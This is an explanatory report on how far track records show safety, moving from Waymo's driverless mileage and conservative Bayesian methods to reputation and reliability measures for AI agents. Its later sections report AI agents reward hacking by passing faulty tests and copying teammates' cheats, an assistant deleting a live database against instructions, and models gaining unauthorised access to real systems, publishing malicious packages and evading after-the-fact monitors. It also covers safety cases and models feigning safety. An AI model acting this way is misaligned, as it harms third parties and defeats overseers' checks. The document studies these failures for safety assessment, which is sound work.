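### Why an improvement is harder to show

Driving 275 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are safer by a given amount usually takes many more miles, because the cars will have some fatal crashes too. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's main results, all at 95% confidence.

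| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Suppose the cars are 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. But the cars' count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √43, or 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is only just wide enough to pass a 95% test, and about half the time the cars would be unlucky and fail it. To cut that chance to 20%, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

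n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' rate. The first number in the brackets sets the 95% confidence, and the second sets the 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so cars that are only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

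*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like this rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little with 43 deaths, but a great deal for very safe cars. If the cars were 80% safer than human drivers, the formula would require only 177 million miles. Cars no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths would not pass the test.

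### What Waymo's miles show about injuries

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, whose taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

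| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, while Waymo had about 180. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Waymo's advantage was greater in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 compared to the 404 expected of human drivers, than in front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared to 169.

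These figures come from the company itself, but outside researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The benefit was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians.

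The human figures in this comparison include drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. Insurance claims over 25 million miles partly fill this gap. In a study that Waymo cites, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Only a very large error could cancel a difference of 82%, so the evidence that these cars injure fewer people in these cities is strong.

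The evidence applies to a particular operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a human in Denver, where it snows every winter. Like the courier with 1,000 summer deliveries, it would have a long record that includes almost no driving on ice.

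### What the same miles show about deaths

Waymo's total is less than 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but its record includes fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in a fatal pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025. Reyes Law, a law firm, examined federal crash reports from June 2025 to July 2026 and found one death in a crash involving an automated vehicle, in Tempe, Arizona. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

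The human rate of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count every death in a crash involving a Waymo, even if the Waymo didn't cause it. An exact calculation, without the bell-curve approximation, gives the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
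| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% ceiling is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. The comparison is rough and partly unfair to Waymo. When several vehicles are in a fatal crash, the national rate spreads the death over all their miles, while this calculation counts it against Waymo's miles alone. The national rate also mixes city streets with country roads and motorways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

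Waymo's record could soon be long enough to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million miles up to March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 711 million miles in a little over two years, which would be enough if nobody else died. Reaching the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take more than 50 years. Most of the miles so far come from a taxi service open to the public, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody could drive far enough to prove safety before release.

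Other evidence suggests that Waymo's death rate is low. The figures for serious injury or death correspond to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

If deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries, Waymo is much safer than human drivers. They plausibly do for familiar kinds of crash, such as those caused by running a red light. But a rare software fault that killed several people at once might not show up in the injury figures beforehand, and a simulation of past human crashes wouldn't include it.

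### Starting from a partial belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only miles driven as evidence. Engineers usually know more about a car, but turning that knowledge into an exact prior is hard. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case method mentioned earlier, needs only the few beliefs that engineers can defend.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In its main example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car has met an engineering target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also believes that the rate can't be below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst.

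Many different priors fit these two beliefs. After a clean record, the least favourable one puts the whole 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, so a slightly dangerous one is the hardest for a clean record to rule out. With ε for the target and p for the human rate, the assessor's confidence after n clean miles is

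confidence = 0.9 × (1 − ε)^n / [0.9 × (1 − ε)^n + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver puts the odds at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as their figure, which uses no prior. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

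The assessor therefore has to justify the 90% with evidence other than the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from checking a simple backup system that stops the car safely, like the fallbacks described earlier. The method also assumes nothing beyond the stated beliefs, so the assessor can never conclude that the car is better than the target, however far it drives.

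For an assessor with the same beliefs, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior is now one in which a good car would kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is very strong evidence that this car isn't a good one. If the assessor could rule out rates below one death per 100 billion miles, about 710 million miles would be enough. Being unable to rule out such low rates hardly matters while the record is clean, but after one death it can more than double the required distance.

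### Expanding in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini published a mathematical version of Bloomfield and Rushby's staged approach in 2022. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that this "confidence bootstrapping" uses CBI to calculate, from past safe driving, a minimum probability of completing the next, limited stretch without a failure.

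A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car has no fault that could kill anyone, and has no idea how often it would kill if it did have one. After n clean miles, the probability that the next m miles are also clean is

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(n + m)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n]

Here q is the death rate of a faulty car. The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses whichever value makes the probability lowest.

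| Length of the next stage | Lowest probability of no deaths |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the miles driven so far | 99.6% |
| As many miles as so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |

Littlewood and Strigini started from complete ignorance and calculated only a 50% chance that a stage as long as the record so far would be safe. The chance is higher here because of the 90% belief that the car has no such fault. An operator that wants at least a 99% chance of a safe stage can expand slowly, but can't multiply its mileage by ten in one step.

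The method helps little at the start. Before the first mile, the lowest probability of completing even the shortest stage without a death is 90%, because a faulty car might kill someone immediately. The first stage therefore needs other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the record omits the type of each failure. They consider a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed hazard). A log that lists only "failures" doesn't distinguish between the two.

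In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion decisions, counting both kinds of error together. The assessor also believes that neither kind can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the required number of decisions is the same whether or not the log can distinguish the two kinds.

The difference appears after the first error. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who also knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion more, a thousand times as many.

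Knowing more can make the assessor less confident if the mistake was a missed hazard. If a good monitor makes nearly all its errors by braking too often and almost never misses a hazard, then a missed hazard is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. The assessor with the vague log can't conclude this, because the mistake may have been a harmless false alarm.

In a more extreme case, the assessor sets a lower limit only on the total error rate and can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of error. After one error of known type, the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no amount of correct operation can restore it.

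These numbers follow from very cautious beliefs, and Salako and Muhammad say that their targets are illustrative and don't translate into deaths per mile. A real assessor with good evidence about both kinds of error would get a smaller gap. Their advice is still useful when the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. The assessor should work through every possible split and keep the least favourable answer. For two failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each.

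Labelling the errors is also difficult. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out which, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator, and the result depends on how the simulator models other drivers.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that a monitor's decisions are independent. When they allowed some doubt about that assumption, confidence rose with the first clean decisions but eventually fell, approaching zero after enough of them. A very long clean run may mean only that conditions have stayed easy.

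### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the CBI work, pointed out that the RAND report makes this assumption. But a self-driving car's software changes often, and a new version may have faults that the old one lacked.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the old version's miles can count as evidence for a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply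 when a car moves to a new city.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start, because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version met the engineering target but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version could reach a lower figure.

In late 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, driving 19 million miles takes more than nine weeks, and driving 170 million takes more than a year and a half. Waymo replaced its software faster than that. Its crash statistics combine all versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a reliable comparison.

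In the autumn of 2025, a faulty software version led Waymo cars to repeatedly drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its software not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on because the software determined that the car might be in the way. The recall covered the software in use from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, a period of 11 weeks and about 22 million miles.

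Nobody was hurt, so these incidents had no effect on Waymo's injury rate, although in one case in Austin a pupil was still in the road when the car drove past. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began its investigation after a media report about one of the incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency thought earlier cases were likely, given how far the fleet had driven.

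Waymo updated the cars by 17 November and recalled 3,067 of them. But the Austin school district reported another violation after the update, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026.

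At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote helper a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, as did five other vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Better driving software alone might not prevent such a mistake, because the car's safety also depends on the people who advise it.

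### One fault in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software share its faults, so a fleet of thousands is vulnerable to common-cause failures, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles per hour. The company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles but at first kept its service running. It suspended service in six cities after videos showed two more cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta (Dallas Observer, *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, 2026).

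Regulators also treat the fleet as one system. In January 2026, a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records an investigation of about 3,067 vehicles, although only one was in the crash.

The calculations above treat each mile as independent, so they don't estimate how many cars could fail together. If a storm follows months of dry weather, many of the cars may encounter their first flood on the same afternoon.

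Shared software also makes faults easier to fix. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every car within days, while thousands of human drivers would each have to learn the same lesson. But someone still has to check that the correction works, as the school bus case showed.

### What safety standards ask for beyond mileage

Standards for vehicle safety don't let a manufacturer rely on miles alone. Salako and Muhammad summarise four of the main ones:

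- **ISO 26262** deals with dangers from electronic systems that malfunction. Engineers rate each danger by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. A manufacturer can use a "proven in use" argument for an existing component, but has to justify it explicitly.
- **ISO 21448** covers dangers that arise although nothing has broken, because the design isn't good enough for the situation. It asks for evidence from design and testing, and for continued work once the cars are on the road.
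- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both standards to components that use AI.
- **UL 4600** provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a claim that an autonomous product is safe to deploy.

The school-bus fault shows why ISO 26262 isn't enough by itself. The sensors worked and the software followed a rule that Waymo had given it, but the rule was wrong for a stopped school bus. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of problem. A proven-in-use argument based on earlier miles wouldn't have helped if the rule, or the way the car applied it, was new.

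Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by testing it against a set of acceptance criteria and preparing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for its intended use. It doesn't use its crash statistics to make that decision, but to check afterward whether the process is working. This is a sensible use of a driving record, although the school-bus and flood recalls show that faulty versions can pass the review.

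American regulation also depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards.

Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change as evidence arrives, with pilot projects and scheduled safety reviews. Such reviews need both crash counts and mileage. Companies that run automated vehicles must report their crashes to NHTSA but, as IIHS points out, they don't have to report mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates.

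## How far can track records support trust in AI agents?

A driverless taxi does one kind of work, its operator can count the miles, and national statistics show how often human drivers crash. AI agents have none of these advantages. The same agent may book a flight and then edit a customer database, and nobody keeps figures on how often office workers accidentally ruin databases. Researchers are designing reputation systems for agents anyway, because agents have started to delegate work to other agents that their owners know nothing about.

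### Reputation schemes for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving agents more freedom as their reputations improve. They warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

They also classify tasks, for example by whether anyone can undo the result. Sending an email can't be undone, so it needs stricter limits than drafting one. Like DeBardeleben's structural trust, such limits can apply regardless of the agent's record. Tasks that are hard to check, such as open-ended research, need either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. The record is least reliable for these tasks, because a client who can't tell a sound research report from a plausible wrong one will record both as successes.

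*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace in which each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, such as debugging or security audits. Each entry includes the outcome and how it was checked. An outcome counts least if it was checked by an automated scan of the code, more if it was checked by automated tests, and most if experts tried hard to find faults. Recent results also count more than old ones.

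In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and ten security audits that only a scanner checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and experts judged 85% of the audits successful. α has the higher pooled beta score, at about 0.92 to β's 0.86. The cards rank β higher because they exclude debugging and give expert review more weight than scanning.

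β is the better choice, but it still falls short on about one audit in seven, and 30 audits are far too few to reveal a rare, disastrous oversight. Chishti and colleagues would also have agents put down collateral, which they lose if they do poor work. Their scheme is a concept without test results, and they list several unsolved problems. There is no standard way to describe a check or measure its strength, and agents could collude with the reviewers who approve their work.

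### What a cheap record is good for

The best argument for basing trust on track records is that they cost little. Outcomes accumulate whether or not anyone uses them, while an expert has to be paid for every review. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Track records are a good way to find agents that often fail in small ways. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of jobs and another on 1%. After 100 jobs each, the worse agent will have an equal or better record less than 1% of the time.

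Agents can also build a record much faster than people can. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 interactions without a failure. A seller who handles 20 orders a day would need 41 years to complete that many, while a thousand copies of an agent, each handling 20 tasks a day, would need 15 days.

### One model, thousands of copies

That calculation treats the tasks as independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a customer's files on any given day. If the copies fail independently, the company sees about one such failure a day and can soon estimate the rate.

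Suppose instead that the copies share a flaw, and that on one day in 10,000 something such as a change to a date format sets it off in all of them, so that 10,000 customers lose their files. The average is still one disaster a day, but there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 days pass without any. The company would then have a clean record of ten million agent-days, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in ten million, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high.

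Updates also make an agent's track record a weaker guide to its future behavior. A human seller's skills usually change slowly, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent's name overnight, and the agent's owner can change its instructions or tools at any time. Waymo's driving record has the same problem, but Waymo knows when its software has changed, while someone who hires an agent may not know when the agent has.

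Agents with different names can also run on the same model. A customer who hires one agent to write a program and another to check it may be hiring the same model twice, in which case two excellent reputations justify little more trust than one.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate also leaves out how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They propose twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry.

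| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool failures, changes in data format or rewording of its instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
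| Safety (2) | How often the agent stays within the rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them |

Consistency of outcome, for example, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in half its runs scores 0. Both succeed on 50% of runs, but only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to give it.

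The safety score combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation on 1%. On the separate metric for harm, the first agent scores 0.75 and the second scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But severity is capped at 1, so a serious violation gets the same value as one that is a thousand times worse.

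The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tests had 165 tasks that required web searches and work with files. The other simulated airline customer service and used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Over that period, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the other tasks.

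Models often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Most handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded their instructions. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

These results come from only two sets of tasks, another AI model judged the violations, and the most recent models compared, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The tests also include too few runs to measure the rate of rare disasters. Even if a model completed five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 runs, without a serious violation, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 2.3%. That upper bound is higher if runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can estimate the rates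 of rarer failures, but only if the tail of the distribution has the same shape beyond the observed data.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that behave well alone may not do so in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Researchers call this kind of cheating, which exploits a flaw in how work is graded, reward hacking.

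When agents running on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When agents copy each other's cheating, they can all cheat on the same problem far more often than they would if they cheated independently. If four agents each cheated independently on 7% of problems, all four would cheat on about one problem in 42,000. But suppose one agent cheats on 7% of problems, the tests accept its code, and each of the other three then copies it with a probability of 94%. All four would then cheat on about 6% of problems, or one in 17.

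Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Warnings also depend on someone noticing the problem, and in Chen's escape-room games most models checked their teammates much less after a run of good results.

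Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

The effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's good result in one setting may therefore not carry over to another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

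A reputation system that relied on the same faulty test would record cheating that passed the test as a success and correct code that failed it as a failure. Customers who chose agents by their scores would then give more work to the ones that cheated.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a later assessment.

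In seven runs, models acted against real systems. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. A track record would contain only that run, but when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

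Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, and found no other cases as severe as the seven runs, which puts the rate at about one in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated the situation as a simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare in the transcripts because the situation was rare. Two newer models also took a severely harmful action in about 30% of tests, though always after stating that the environment was simulated.

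Tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had included a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within its limits. However, Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness, which are the kind of precursors Paté-Cornell recommends watching for.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found on 28 July that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise (*Incident Report*). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

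| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The clean runs are weak evidence about any one of the five other models. Those models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine without an incident. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

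AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these unusual conditions, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. But earlier models may have a reassuring record partly because there were things they could not yet do.

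### From track records to safety cases

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider how a developer could argue that its AI systems won't cause a catastrophe. They define a black swan as a rare but catastrophic failure. Such a failure may appear only after release, because a system receives far more inputs in use than in testing. They see black swans as a fundamental obstacle to showing that every copy of a model will always behave safely, so they concentrate on fault tolerance, designing the whole system to stay safe when individual models misbehave.

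Rare failures in AI agents are like brake failures in cars. A brake cable may snap so rarely that none does in testing, but some will snap once enough cars are on the road. Designers can protect drivers by giving each wheel its own brakes. Similarly, a developer could have several "watchdog" models check an agent's actions, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail at once.

Fault tolerance makes a track record more useful because the developer can plant test cases and count how many each monitor misses, instead of waiting for a catastrophe. But extra monitors add little protection if the same misleading explanation can get past all of them. Anthropic found such an explanation when it tested its safeguards on the 2026 incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment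 as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers list the causes that could make several models fail together and show that each is unlikely. Their list includes similar training data, a strategy that gets past every watchdog, and models that pretend to be safe until they have a good chance to defect. They say the list is probably incomplete, and Vaid's experiments suggest adding agents that copy a teammate's cheat, which they did without needing a secret plan. Releasing a system in stages can reveal a gradual rise in separate failures, but Clymer and colleagues warn that correlated failures can be catastrophic without any gradual rise beforehand.

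Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a track record as one part of its safety argument. It claims that, given experience with earlier Anthropic models, newer ones are unlikely to have severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. But any undiscovered misalignment in the earlier models would be missing from that experience, so the record alone can't support the claim. Anthropic also relies on evidence from its training methods and tests, and acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

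The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and found the report far from sufficient to confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

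Clymer and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an inability argument, meaning that the models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. They expect developers to rely on it less as models become more powerful, and to rely more on controls and eventually on the models' own trustworthiness. That change may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If earlier models avoided catastrophe mainly because they could not cause one, their clean record is weak evidence about more capable successors.
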